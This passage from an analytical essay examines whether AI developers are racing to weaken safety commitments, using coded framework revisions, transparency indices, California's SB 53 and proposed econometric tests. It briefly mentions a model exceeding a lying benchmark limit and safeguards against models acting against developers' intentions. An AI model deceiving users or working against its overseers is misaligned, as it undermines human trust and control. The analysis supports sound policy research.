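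The passage cites four works for this. In one, Guasti and Koenig-Archibugi looked for a race to the bottom in labor rights and found none. Their subject doesn't match the passage either, because they studied governments rather than firms, and the protection of unions rather than the safety of products. They didn't examine development costs or network effects. Another, by Gareth Porter, is about whether trade competition causes a race to the bottom in countries' pollution standards or keeps already low standards from rising. The other two are about the economics of online platforms and about companies sharing intellectual property.

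The claim could still be true. According to the same passage, direct studies of safety investment in AI are lacking. It also includes a more relevant example from early commercial aviation, where airlines with thin profit margins sometimes skimped on safety. But a reader who saw four citations would reasonably think researchers had measured the effect several times, and at least one of those studies suggests the opposite.

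The 2026 edition handles the point better. Its passage on competition says only that firms investing heavily in safety "may face competitive disadvantages", and it no longer cites Guasti and Koenig-Archibugi. It relies mostly on theoretical models of AI races and on policy papers, including the one by Askell, Brundage and Hadfield. These sources fit the claim, but they mostly explain why companies might cut corners rather than measure whether they do.

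Carruthers and Lamoreaux conclude that regulatory races are rare, but they are writing about governments competing for firms that can migrate, so their conclusion doesn't settle the question for AI. Two AI developers in the same city can race to the bottom without governments competing for them, as long as customers or investors favor whichever one releases first.

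## What coded AI safety frameworks show

When an AI developer revises its safety framework, anyone with the old version can compare the two line by line. Zhu compared the public versions from the twelve developers that published a framework after the 2024 Seoul summit. Of the earlier commitments that changed, three quarters became weaker, disappeared or moved to another document. But that share falls below half if new commitments count as improvements, and the comparison doesn't show why companies made the changes.

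### From policies to data

Five of the twelve developers had published only one version, so the results on change come from the other seven: Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, xAI and the South Korean internet company Naver. These seven had made 19 revisions, and Zhu traced twelve of them. Six of the seven excluded revisions were Anthropic's. For five of those six, the company had published a marked-up copy showing every edit, so they contained no undisclosed changes, which were Zhu's main interest. As a check, Zhu traced one of these five and found that 56 commitments had stayed the same, four had become weaker and one was new. If the others were similar, excluding them made little difference to the overall direction of change.

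Zhu counts any statement that the company will do something as a commitment, whether the wording is "must" or only "may". Each commitment in the older version gets a code based on what happened to it in the newer one. The examples in the table are invented, and all start from the promise "We will test each new model for biological risks before release."

| Code | What the newer version contains |
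|---|---|
| Kept | "Before release, we will test each new model for biological risks." |
| Strengthened | The same promise, plus "Outside experts will repeat the tests." |
| Weakened | "We may test new models for biological risks before release." |
| Removed | Nothing on the subject |
| Moved | Nothing binding, but the promise survives in a separate document or a list of recommendations |
| Added | A promise about hacking risks, which the older version did not mention |

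Zhu counted new wording as a change only if it altered what the commitment covers, what triggers it, who carries it out, how binding it is, what the company will disclose, or what happens as a result. Google DeepMind, for example, used to define one danger level as AI progress accelerating substantially, such as doubling, from its 2020–2024 rate. The next version referred only to "historical rates", and Zhu coded the commitment as weakened. Zhu also coded a commitment as weakened when it became stricter in one respect and looser in another.

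The result was 710 records, of which 173 were additions and 537 were earlier commitments. A commitment that lasted through several revisions appears once for each revision. Companies weakened, removed or moved 230 of the earlier commitments, strengthened 77, and left about 230 materially unchanged. Zhu reports that the 230 weakened, removed or moved commitments made up 75% of 306 changes. The rows of Zhu's table add up to 307, which gives the same percentage.

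### Three quarters or less than half?

The 75% covers only earlier commitments that changed. Companies weakened, removed or moved 43% of all earlier commitments and strengthened 14%. If each addition counts as a strengthening, the 230 weakenings are 48% of the 480 total changes.

| Company | Weakened, removed or moved | Strengthened | Added | Weakening share without additions | Weakening share with additions |
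|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 103 | 14 | 48 | 88% | 62% |
| Google DeepMind | 23 | 17 | 19 | 58% | 39% |
| Meta | 11 | 13 | 57 | 46% | 14% |
| Microsoft | 9 | 4 | 8 | 69% | 43% |
| Naver | 11 | 4 | 9 | 73% | 46% |
| OpenAI | 30 | 2 | 10 | 94% | 71% |
| xAI | 43 | 23 | 22 | 65% | 49% |
| All seven | 230 | 77 | 173 | 75% | 48% |

A third of the additions come from Meta's 2026 revision. Without Meta, the share with additions would be 55%, so whether weakenings are a majority depends on that one revision.

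Also, probably not every addition makes a framework stricter. A new sentence saying that a company "may" consult outside experts counts as an addition, although it requires nothing. Naver's earlier framework was available only as a summary, so some of Naver's additions may be details that the summary left out.

Some additions replace something the company dropped, so the totals depend on how the coder matches old text with new. Anthropic used to require a full assessment of a model once its effective computing power had grown fourfold. Version 3.0 dropped that trigger and introduced risk reports every three to six months. Zhu first coded the trigger as removed, but on review decided that the reports were its counterpart and changed the code to weakened. A coder who saw no connection could count the same edit as one removal and one addition.

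The weakening share also depends on how mixed changes are counted. Excluding the 54 commitments that became both stricter and looser lowers the original share from 75% to 70%. Counting them all as strengthenings, along with all the additions, lowers it to about 37%. That figure is too generous to the companies, and 75% is too harsh if readers take it to describe whole frameworks. Most reasonable ways of counting support the narrower finding that companies loosened existing promises much more often than they tightened them, while also making many new ones.

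### Big promises and small ones

The 75% and 48% figures are not weighted by how much each commitment matters, so the following two changes each count as one weakening. Microsoft used to promise a discussion every six months about improving its framework, and now promises one at least every twelve. Anthropic's first framework committed the company to pause scaling its models, or delay releasing them, if it couldn't keep up with its own safety procedures. In the second version, it promised instead to "act promptly to reduce interim risk to acceptable levels".

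Suppose a company drops a promise to pause and adds nine minor promises about paperwork. One of the ten changes is a weakening, so the weakening share is 10%. If the promise to pause matters twenty times as much as each of the others, the weighted share is 20 out of 29, or 69%. Choosing the weights would require knowing how much each promise reduces the risk of a disaster, which nobody has measured.

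Counting also gives more weight to subjects that companies describe in many separate sentences. Governance, such as committees and review dates, accounts for 86 of the 480 changes, while the involvement of outside evaluators accounts for 20. A company could drop all outside evaluation and barely affect the total. Brunel and Levinson raised a similar objection to measures of environmental stringency, which compress many kinds of rules into one number.

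### Did companies announce the changes?

Zhu also compared each change with what the company had published about the revision, such as a changelog or a blog post. xAI had published no such material. At the other six companies, 70% of weakenings went unannounced, compared with 52% of strengthenings.

"Unannounced" here includes changes that a company mentioned too vaguely for readers to tell what had changed. For example, Google DeepMind's announcement described the definitions of its danger levels as "sharpened", although one of them no longer included numbers. Companies didn't mention 33% of weakenings and 30% of strengthenings at all, a difference that could easily be due to chance. They were therefore about equally likely to mention either kind of change, but they were less clear about weakenings.

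The pattern appeared in seven of the eight revisions that came with an account. If each revision were equally likely to lean either way, seven or more would lean the same way about 7% of the time. Some comparisons also rest on very few cases, such as OpenAI's two strengthenings. Zhu draws no conclusion about motives, and changelog writers may just be more interested in what they added.

Vague announcements could affect a race, because companies can follow a rival's cut only if they notice it. But a rival that is interested enough can compare the two versions itself, as Zhu did.

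### One human and several copies of Claude

A version of Claude, Anthropic's AI model, did the first round of coding. Zhu, the only human coder, then checked 244 of the 710 records individually and a sample of 45 from the rest. Next, Zhu had the model repeat the whole task three times and re-examined the 249 records on which any run disagreed with the existing codes. A further blind round of coding led to more corrections.

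After these checks, the share of changes coded as weakening fell only from 77% to 75%. The share that companies didn't mention at all fell from 53% to 30%, mostly because Zhu reclassified many of these changes as vaguely announced.

Two other Claude models also coded a sample of fifty records. Zhu measured their agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means the agreement expected by chance. Alpha was 0.92 for whether a commitment had become stronger or weaker, but about 0.6 for whether the company had announced the change, below the 0.667 usually required for even tentative conclusions. Most disagreements were about whether an announcement was clear or vague, and the gap between 70% and 52% depends on that distinction. The finding that companies were less open about weakenings is therefore much less secure than the finding that weakenings were common.

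High agreement doesn't show that the codes are right, because every coder followed Zhu's rules and so would have treated a mixed change as a weakening. Models from the same family may also misread a sentence in the same way. In the sample of fifty, the two other models put the weakening share at 77% and 78%, compared with 85% under Zhu's codes, so Zhu may lean slightly towards seeing weakenings. Using Claude to judge Anthropic, whose revisions supplied more than a third of the changes to earlier commitments, is an obvious conflict of interest. However, Anthropic's weakening share is the second highest of the seven. The most useful check would be for people with no stake in the result to code the texts themselves, using the materials Zhu has published.

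### Scoring a framework against an outside standard

Zhu measured how frameworks changed but not how demanding they were to begin with. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scores the frameworks of the same twelve developers against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. One criterion is whether the company states the maximum risk it is willing to accept. Each framework gets a score from 0 to 100% on each criterion, and firm promises score higher than phrases like "we may consider". Unlike Zhu, Stelling and colleagues also weighted the criteria by importance, although the weights are their own judgment.

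Anthropic scored highest at 34%, followed by OpenAI at 33%. Cohere, a Canadian developer, scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. These scores are low partly because the criteria describe what older industries have learned over decades. But companies could score much higher by copying one another, since a framework that combined the best existing answer to each criterion would score 54%.

Low scores could mean that competition is keeping standards down, or simply that the field is young. As a rough check, the five companies that Stelling and colleagues consider the leaders in AI capabilities (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI) average 25%, and the other seven average 15%. If competition at the frontier were the main thing holding frameworks back, the leaders should score lower than the others. But the gap doesn't show that competition raises standards either. The leaders'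 models are more dangerous and attract more scrutiny, and either could explain their longer and more careful documents. Comparisons between Delaware companies and others had the same self-selection problem.

Rankings also depend on the criteria. Meta scored slightly higher than Google DeepMind here, while AI Lab Watch, which also considers what companies do outside their frameworks, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%. Stelling and colleagues also disclose that their organization, SaferAI, helped write the framework of G42, the Emirati company that came third.

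A score can go out of date quickly. Anthropic's 34% is for version 2.2 of its framework, which it replaced in February 2026. By Zhu's count, the new version weakened, removed or moved 56 of the earlier commitments and strengthened four. xAI and Google DeepMind revised their frameworks while Stelling and colleagues were working, and both lost points on several criteria. These losses are consistent with Zhu's results but don't independently confirm them, because Zhu used some of the same changes as examples to guide the coding.

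### A transparency index with new questions

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on how much they disclose about their data, their models and how people use them. The average score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to about 41 in 2025, but the two scores come from different tests, so the drop doesn't by itself show that companies became less open.

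Of the 100 indicators, 55 were new in 2025, 36 were revised, and nine were unchanged. Some revisions made a point harder to earn. For example, a company used to get credit for any clear description of several things its model could do. In 2025 it had to list the capabilities it had specifically trained for, so a company that published the same information in both years could lose the point.

The companies in the index also changed. Four of the 13 were new: Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI. These four scored 21.5 on average and the other nine scored 49, so the newcomers account for about half of the 17-point fall.

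Companies also cooperated less. According to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the share of contacted companies that agreed to submit a report fell from 74% in 2024 to 30% in 2025. Wan and colleagues had to gather the information themselves for six of the 13 companies. They may have missed something, which would lower a company's score, but refusing to submit a report also makes a company less open. Some companies clearly did withdraw information, including the Israeli developer AI21 Labs, which disclosed the computing power and energy it used for training in 2024 but not in 2025.

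Transparency probably declined at several companies, but the averages can't show by how much. A fair comparison would use only the nine unchanged indicators and the nine companies scored in both years, which would leave very little data. IBM and Writer raised their scores substantially even though the test was harder.

IBM and Writer are two of the four companies that sell mainly to other businesses. These four scored more than twice as high on average as companies that sell to both businesses and consumers. Wan and colleagues suggest that business customers want to know what they are buying because they take on some of the risk. If so, competition for those customers would push companies to disclose more. But four companies are too few to establish this, and one of them, Amazon, scored slightly below the overall average.

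The index covered five of the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, and all five ranked near the middle. Wan and colleagues think large AI companies want to avoid a bad score but gain little from a very good one. Companies with the same incentives can end up with similar standards without reacting to each other.

### What companies did

Frameworks and disclosures are records of what companies say, and they may be as poor a guide to practice as labor laws were.

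Stelling and colleagues list six companies that promised a framework at the Seoul summit but had not published one, including Mistral in France and Zhipu in China. Both their study and Zhu's covered only companies with frameworks, so the results leave out the companies that broke this promise.

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, looked for evidence that 16 companies had kept the promises they made to the U.S. government in 2023 and 2024. They divided the promises into 30 yes-or-no items and searched what the companies had published by the end of 2024. Scores averaged 53% and ranged from 83% for OpenAI to 13% for Apple, which had signed only five months before the cutoff. Companies scored worst on protecting model weights, the files someone would need to steal to run a copy of the model, with eleven of them scoring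 zero.

A zero means only that Wang and colleagues found no public proof that the company kept its promise. Most of the promises didn't require companies to publish anything, and a company may have good reasons not to describe its security in detail. Some of the companies hardly develop models, so they had few weights to protect. When Wan and colleagues looked at a partly different group of companies a year later, eight of the 13 described how they protect their weights, in some cases because the index had asked them to. Researchers who treated every zero as a broken promise would have mistaken some of these new disclosures for better security.

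Individual cases can come closer to showing a breach. Gallagher, in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, describes several cases found by the Midas Project, an advocacy group that tracks companies' safety policies. In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it had placed in its "High" category for cybersecurity. Gallagher argues that OpenAI's framework therefore required safeguards against the model acting against its developers' intentions, and that the safeguards fell short. OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous, that the requirement applied only to models that could also work independently for long periods, and that it had no robust way to test for that ability. Nobody outside the company has the authority to settle such a dispute before a release.

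The clearest case is xAI's limit on how often its models could lie in a test called MASK, which it set at below 50% in August 2025. According to Gallagher, xAI released a coding model a week later that scored 71.9%, and said that the limit didn't apply to a model designed for coding. By Zhu's account, xAI replaced the numerical limit with a general statement about acceptable risk in June 2026. Zhu's data therefore record a weakening ten months after xAI had released a model above the limit, which makes the recorded date the wrong one for testing whether xAI was following a competitor.

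These cases can't show how often companies break their promises, because the Midas Project looks for violations and has nothing to report when a company runs every test it promised. There is also contrary evidence, such as the extra safeguards against biological weapons that several companies adopted in 2025.

A strict commitment can also distort the tests that decide when it applies. Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's original framework, said that it had created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities". Finding a dangerous capability could have forced Anthropic to slow down while its competitors continued. Karnofsky doesn't believe the company made unreasonable judgments as a result. But a company under such pressure could leave the wording of a strict framework unchanged and become less careful in deciding whether a model has a dangerous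 capability.

### Direction without a cause

Each of Zhu's records identifies the company, the revision, the type of commitment, what happened to it and whether the company announced the change. To test for a race, a researcher would also need to know what the company's rivals had done beforehand, how close behind they were, or how much business the company would have lost by keeping the old commitment. The data include none of this, so they can't be used to estimate a reaction function.

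The companies also had other reasons to rewrite their frameworks. Six of the twelve revisions date from 2026, after the European Union had published its code of practice and California's law had taken effect. Several companies could have made similar changes that year because the rules had changed for all of them (a common shock). Companies may also have dropped some commitments because those proved impractical.

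Companies that explained why they weakened their frameworks gave different reasons. Microsoft's changelog says it adjusted the schedule for updating its framework to match its regulatory obligations, and the European code requires a review only once every twelve months. A legal minimum seems to have lowered a voluntary standard here. When Anthropic gave up its commitment to pause on its own, its chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, told *Time* that the company couldn't make such commitments alone while competitors were "blazing ahead". A company in a race to the bottom would say this, but blaming competitors is also convenient for a company that wanted more freedom anyway. Zhu coded both changes as weakened.

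## Which of the economists' tests can be run on AI

Researchers can't test for a race with Zhu's data alone, but they could adapt each of the economists' designs to AI. The easiest question to test is probably whether customers penalize developers for being cautious. The most important is whether developers lower their safety standards when competitors do, but there are too few developers to test this well.

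### California's law as an experiment

The Clean Air Act studies compared factories under strict rules with similar factories under looser ones. The closest AI counterpart to the strict rules is California's SB 53, which took effect on January 1, 2026. It requires companies to publish a safety framework, disclose more about how they define and assess catastrophic risks, and report certain safety incidents, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025).

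The law's size thresholds could separate otherwise similar companies. Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* explains that the law covers developers that train models with very large amounts of computing power, and puts those with revenue above $500 million a year in a separate category. Ideally, a researcher would compare companies just above $500 million with those just below. But few developers are near that line, and one that is near it is probably growing fast, so its safety practices would be changing anyway.

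Zhu made a simpler comparison, between revisions published before and after the law took effect. The share of changes that companies left unannounced, or announced only vaguely, rose from 60% to 67%. The share of changed commitments that became weaker fell from 78% to 72%.

Zhu draws no causal conclusion from these figures. The 60% comes from only three revisions and the 67% from five, because xAI published no accounts of its changes. Individual revisions ranged from 56% to 75% before the law and from 48% to 86% after it, so a gap of seven points could easily be chance. The two groups also contain different companies, with only three developers in both. The table shows those three separately, using Zhu's counts.

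| Developer | Unannounced, before | Unannounced, after | Weakened, before | Weakened, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 56% | 67% | 82% | 93% |
| Google DeepMind | 75% | 48% | 74% | 38% |
| xAI | no account | no account | 59% | 71% |
| These three together | 61% | 63% | 74% | 78% |
| All seven developers | 60% | 67% | 78% | 72% |

When the comparison is limited to developers that made revisions both before and after the law, the share of revisions that weakened standards rises slightly instead of falling, and the rise in unannounced changes nearly disappears. Anthropic and Google DeepMind moved in opposite directions on both measures, which would be odd if the law were the main influence on either company.

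Companies also had months to prepare. Plural's *Artificial intelligence models* (2025), a record of the bill's progress, shows that a senator introduced it on January 7, 2025, and the Assembly passed it on September 12. Google DeepMind published a new framework ten days later. Anthropic published a separate compliance framework on December 19, and xAI revised its framework on December 30, two days before the law took effect. Zhu's split places all three before the law. Moving only the Google DeepMind revision to the period after the law would widen the gap in unannounced changes from seven points to twelve.

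This anticipation is hard to correct for because the bill kept changing, and a company preparing in the summer of 2025 could not have known which version would become law. An analysis by the California State Assembly describes an earlier version that would have required audits from 2030 and defined a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 100 people. The final law requires no audits and sets the threshold at 50 people, according to AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a copy of the text in a database of AI laws.

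### The missing control group

A before-and-after comparison needs developers that the law didn't apply to, and hardly any of those have usable records. Amazon, Cohere, G42, Magic and NVIDIA have each published only one numbered or dated version of their frameworks, so a researcher can't calculate what share of their commitments was weakened. Comparing a developer's behavior inside and outside California isn't possible either, because developers usually have one framework for the whole world.

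The European Union's code of practice is no easier to use. Companies choose whether to sign it, so signers may have already been more cautious, just as companies that chose to incorporate in Delaware may have already been better managed. The code's effects are also hard to separate from those of California's law.

The companies these laws cover may also have shaped them. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* (Williams and Freund) notes that developers' own frameworks were a foundation for the rules in California, New York and the EU. A law that copies what large developers already do will change little when it takes effect. *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) points out that big American developers are warning of danger just as cheaper Chinese models erode their commercial advantage. If developers support a law partly because it would burden their rivals, competition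 helped to produce the law, so its date is a poor starting point for measuring competition.

The penalties are also small. Stelling and colleagues report that a company can be fined up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework, though what counts as a violation is unclear. For a company with $500 million in annual revenue, that is 0.2% of the total. If a study found no effect, the reason might only be that companies ignore small fines.

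A comparison within each company would be more convincing. Greenstone used factories that didn't emit a pollutant to check whether the pollution rules or a local recession had caused a decline. Promises about smaller harms, such as bad medical advice to individual users, could play the same role because they fall outside the law's definition of catastrophic risk. If a company's promises about catastrophic risks changed direction in 2026 and its other safety promises didn't, a new chief executive or a shortage of money would be an unlikely explanation. Researchers would have to code many more documents, though, and the comparison could mislead them, since a company might have shifted resources from one kind of safety to the other.

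Incident reports will be of limited use for this purpose. Companies have had to file them only since the law took effect, so there are no earlier figures to compare them with.

### Measuring how developers react

Estimating a reaction function would test directly whether developers follow each other, but it requires scoring each developer at regular intervals. Stelling and colleagues' scores could be a starting point if someone repeated the scoring every few months, but they measure only what developers promise in their frameworks. Better scores would also cover practice, such as how many days a developer tests a model before release and whether outsiders can test it before then.

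Guasti and Koenig-Archibugi's five design choices for labor rights would all carry over to developers, with some changes.

They looked only at years in which competitors' practices had worsened. AI researchers should also separate cases where rivals weaken their safety practices from cases where they improve them, because both happen. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive announced on November 30, 2026, that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety measures could keep up. If a rival now delayed a release too, a simple reaction function would count this as developers following each other, and a careless reader might mistake it for a race to the bottom. A score based only on frameworks could miss the pause.

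The labor study measured competition between two countries by how similar their exports were. The equivalent for AI developers is how many customers they share. Two companies that both sell coding assistants compete more closely with each other than either does with a company that mainly runs a search engine in South Korea.

A competitor's size matters too, but market share is probably the wrong way to measure it. A small company with the best model may put more pressure on others than a large company whose model is a year old. Researchers could weight rivals by how capable their models are and see whether the result changes.

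Exposure to competition should also differ between developers, as it did between countries. If a rival's safety score falls by 10 points, a developer one month ahead of that rival has much more reason to react than one ten months ahead. Dividing the drop by the lead in months gives 10 for the first developer and 1 for the second.

The hardest part is finding an instrument, which has to change one developer's standards without affecting its rivals in any other way. An accident at one company may not meet this condition. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI began rewriting its framework after one of its models came close to a critical level of hacking ability. But other developers also read the news, and may have changed their rules because they learned something about hacking, not because OpenAI changed its own.

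Anthropic's dispute with the U.S. government has a similar flaw as an instrument for how OpenAI reacts to Anthropic's safety standards, because the dispute affected OpenAI's business directly. According to Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows*, the Defense Department cut its use of Claude after Anthropic refused to let its models be used for autonomous weapons or domestic surveillance. That was a shock to one company, but hours later OpenAI announced a deal to supply models for classified networks.

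### Nineteen revisions against 884 observations

Even with a good instrument, researchers would have very little data. Guasti and Koenig-Archibugi had 884 observations, while Zhu found 19 revisions by seven developers over almost three years. Other things being equal, an estimate's margin of error shrinks with the square root of the number of observations, so with 19 observations it would be about seven times as wide. A margin of plus or minus 0.05 would become plus or minus 0.34, too wide to distinguish no reaction from a strong one.

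Counting commitments instead of revisions still leaves too few independent observations. Zhu traced 537 earlier commitments through twelve revisions, or about 45 in each, but a company rewrites the commitments in a revision together, often for a single reason. If the outcomes within a revision have a correlation of 0.3, the 537 records contain only as much information as about 38 independent ones.

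Controls for each period would distort the estimate, as they did for Davies and Vadlamannati. With seven equally weighted developers, comparing them within a single quarter would produce an estimated reaction of −6 whatever the developers did.

Regulators will get more data. Companies that sign the EU code must send each new version of their framework to the EU's AI Office within five business days, so the office could build a complete and accurately dated record. Outsiders can't do this. Zhu found nine cases in which a company had replaced a file without giving it a new version number. In one, Meta had narrowed its framework so that it no longer covered models that only matched the most capable existing ones.

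### Written permission to follow a rival

Some developers have said in advance how they might react to competitors. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025), a brief from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), examined thirteen published frameworks. In at least six of them, the developers (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon) explicitly or implicitly judged a model partly by how much risk it would add to what competitors' models already posed. The reasoning is that if a rival already sells a dangerous model without safeguards, one more such model makes little difference. Williams and colleagues find it hard to imagine an airline persuading a regulator to accept lower safety standards because a competitor had killed more passengers.

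OpenAI's clause is the most detailed. Before relaxing its safeguards, the company must confirm that a rival has released a dangerous system without comparable safeguards, and judge that relaxing its own would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change, stay more protective than the rival, and share information to support the claim that it is more protective.

A clause like this implies an unusual reaction function, in which the company would react to a laxer rival but ignore a stricter one. Konisky looked for this lopsided pattern among American states. The company would also react to the least careful rival rather than to the average. Suppose three equally capable rivals score 8 and one drops to 2. The average falls only from 8 to 6, but the lowest score falls from 8 to 2. A study using the usual weighted average could therefore badly misjudge how much pressure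 the company was under. Researchers should try the lowest score among comparable rivals as well as the average.

Researchers would also need to know what each company believed about its rivals. Williams and colleagues explain that developers keep many safeguards confidential and struggle to assess even their own models. Anthropic, for example, released Claude Opus 4 before determining whether the model had passed the threshold for stronger protection. A developer could lower its standards because it wrongly believed a rival had done so, and data on the companies' actual standards would not show that it was responding to its rival.

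Companies might also relax their safeguards in steps that each seem negligible but add up to a large change. Williams and colleagues call this a "boiling frog" dynamic. A study that looked for sudden responses would miss it, so researchers should also compare standards over several years.

### Anthropic changes its starting point

In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Holden Karnofsky writes that earlier versions of Anthropic's framework always said the company might revise key commitments if other developers didn't make similar ones. Williams and Freund explain that before the February 2026 revision, Anthropic started with strong safeguards and would lower them only if competitors lagged behind. For future models, it now starts with weaker safeguards and will strengthen them if competitors do the same or if it has a clear lead.

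The difference matters most when a company doesn't know what its competitors are doing. Suppose strong safeguards score 8 and basic ones score 5. A company without good evidence about its rivals stayed at 8 under the old rule but stays at 5 under the new one. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) says that the company will often lack the information to tell which situation it is in. Its standards could therefore fall even if no rival had changed anything, and none of that fall would appear as an effect of competition in a reaction function.

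The new version also commits Anthropic to raise its safety standards when competitors' standards are higher. If all competitors with highly capable models can show strong evidence of safety, Anthropic will match or exceed them, and will delay its own models until it can. If a single competitor adopts a better safeguard at a reasonable cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it, but won't necessarily delay its models. The July 2026 version of the framework still included the appendix containing these promises.

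A company that says it is willing to react to its rivals may not have done so yet. Anthropic wrote that the situation it feared, in which it paused while less careful developers moved ahead, "has not yet arisen", and Williams and Freund note that it did not lower any existing safeguards. The revision could still be part of a race, since companies can lower a standard because they expect rivals to lower theirs. But that motive is hard to separate from others. The old policy gave the company a reason not to recognize dangerous capabilities, and the revision came during the dispute with the Defense Department.

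Beliefs like Anthropic's seem to be common among executives. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had both suggested that no company could slow down alone without help from regulators. Nine months later Anthropic paused its releases anyway. Executives' statements about competition are therefore an unreliable guide to what their companies will do. A confidential survey of safety staff, like Engel's survey of state regulators, might be better, because researchers could ask about particular decisions after they were made.

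Williams and Freund worried that other companies would use Anthropic's revision as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. Zhu's counts allow a crude check. In other companies' revisions before Anthropic's, 75% of the changed commitments became weaker, compared with 58% in the four revisions that followed it by July 2026, from Meta, Google DeepMind, xAI and Naver. The earlier group includes Microsoft's revision, which is from the same month as Anthropic's. Moving it to the later group raises the 58% to 60%. These figures give no sign that Anthropic's revision led others to weaken their commitments, but the two groups contain different companies, and five months may be too short to see an effect.

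Individual changes can still look like a response to a competitor. In April 2026, six weeks after Anthropic's revision, Meta replaced a rule against releasing high-risk models with one that allows their release if safeguards reduce the risk enough. Meta could have been reacting to Anthropic, or it could have been preparing the revision for months. Meta's drafts from before February would help settle the question, as an early draft of Delaware's SB 21 would have in that case.

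### When a policy change looks like a race

Developers often act at the same time for reasons other than imitation. Eight of them published new or revised frameworks between February 3 and 17, 2025. Companies had promised frameworks at the Seoul summit, and the next summit was in Paris that month. A researcher who knew only the publication dates might conclude that the other developers were quickly imitating Meta.

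A government can lower standards in the same way. Suppose it stops requiring developers to test their models for hacking ability before selling them to federal agencies. Developers A and B both sell to agencies, and each cuts its testing enough to lower its safety score by 8 points. Each also lets its score drop by another 0.2 points for every point the other's falls. Developer C doesn't sell to agencies and is too small for A and B to notice, but it reacts to them at the same rate.

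| Developer | Direct effect of the policy | Reaction to rivals | Total change |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | −8 | −2 | −10 |
| B | −8 | −2 | −10 |
| C | 0 | −2 | −2 |

A researcher who compared A with B would see both scores fall by 10 points and estimate a reaction of 1, five times the true figure. With no reaction, both scores would fall by 8 points and the estimate would still be 1.

C's score falls by 2 points when its rivals' scores fall by 10, which gives the correct reaction of 0.2. The policy change that invalidates the comparison between A and B is a good instrument for estimating C's reaction if it affects C only through A and B. That condition would fail if C had been testing its models because it hoped to sell to agencies one day, or if the same change in political mood had persuaded C's managers that nobody cared about safety any more.

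Researchers should therefore look for policies that apply to only some developers, and then study the others. California's law could serve this purpose if enough smaller companies published frameworks and revised them, but too few do so now.

### Safety spending

The AI equivalent of abatement cost would be the share of a developer's budget spent on safety. Even if companies published this figure, it could fall without anyone becoming less careful.

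Suppose a survey covers three kinds of work with equal budgets. Chatbot developers spend 5% on safety, makers of coding agents spend 10%, and researchers building systems that can hack into networks spend 30%, so the average is 15%. If the hacking research then moves to a government laboratory outside the survey, the average falls to 7.5%, although no project's spending has changed. Departures like this could hide the effect of strict rules in the trade studies, but in an AI survey they would look like a race to the bottom. Researchers can avoid this error by tracking each kind of work separately, including models that companies use internally and never sell.

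Deciding what counts as safety spending would be hard too. Testing whether a model lies protects the public but also improves the product. The same problem arose with furnaces that were both cleaner and more efficient.

Constantin gives a rare figure for the overhead of OpenAI's new monitoring, about 20% in computing power. If that applied to all of a developer's computing, and computing made up half its costs, monitoring would add 10% to costs. Pollution control cost the average American industry about 1% of value added. The comparison is rough because the new monitoring may cover only some of OpenAI's systems, but it is a reason not to assume that AI safety costs as little as pollution control did.

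### Customers, launches and share prices

As a counterpart to the trade studies, researchers could measure how many customers leave when a developer adds safeguards. Companies that let customers switch between many models have daily records of which ones they choose, which would provide thousands of observations instead of a few dozen. Fixed effects for each model would remove lasting differences in quality. The main problem is that developers often add safeguards on the day they release a better model, so the two effects would be hard to separate. Safeguards that a developer adds to an existing model would give a cleaner test.

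Customers may also reward caution. Axios reports that Anthropic's app rose to the top of Apple's download charts in the days after the company refused the Pentagon. That dispute was unusually public and concerned weapons and surveillance, so it is weak evidence of whether customers would notice an extra month of testing.

Researchers could study the launch dates of AI models the way economists studied the locations of factories. If strict rules drive business away, new models should launch later in countries that tighten their rules than in other countries. Researchers could compare many models across many countries, before and after a rule changed. They would have to separate the effect of AI safety rules from that of privacy and consumer law, which can also delay a launch, and choose countries whose other laws stayed the same. This is one of the more practical designs, but like the factory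 studies, it leaves out how governments respond.

Share prices are less promising. An event study needs a listed company, a precise date and news that investors didn't expect. Unlisted developers get a new valuation only when they raise money or someone sells a stake. For the technology giants, safety policy explains only a small part of share price movements. If a change in a framework were worth $10 billion to a company with a market value of $3 trillion, its shares should rise by a third of a percent. If they normally move by about 1.5% in a day, a researcher would need around 80 similar events to detect the effect, far more than the 19 revisions on record. Unannounced changes are even harder to study this way, because investors may not notice them on the day they are made.

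A new law that surprised investors would be easier to study, since it could affect many companies at once. Share prices would show what the law was worth to shareholders, but not whether it made the public safer.

### Who followed whom among governments?

Several governments have changed direction on AI since the start of 2025. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* lists many of the dates. On January 23, 2025, President Trump signed an executive order that treated existing AI policies as obstacles to American leadership. On February 11, Vice President Vance told the Paris summit that excessive regulation could kill the industry. Three days later, Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. On April 9, the European Commission published a plan to make Europe a leader in AI, and in November it proposed delaying some of the AI Act's rules.

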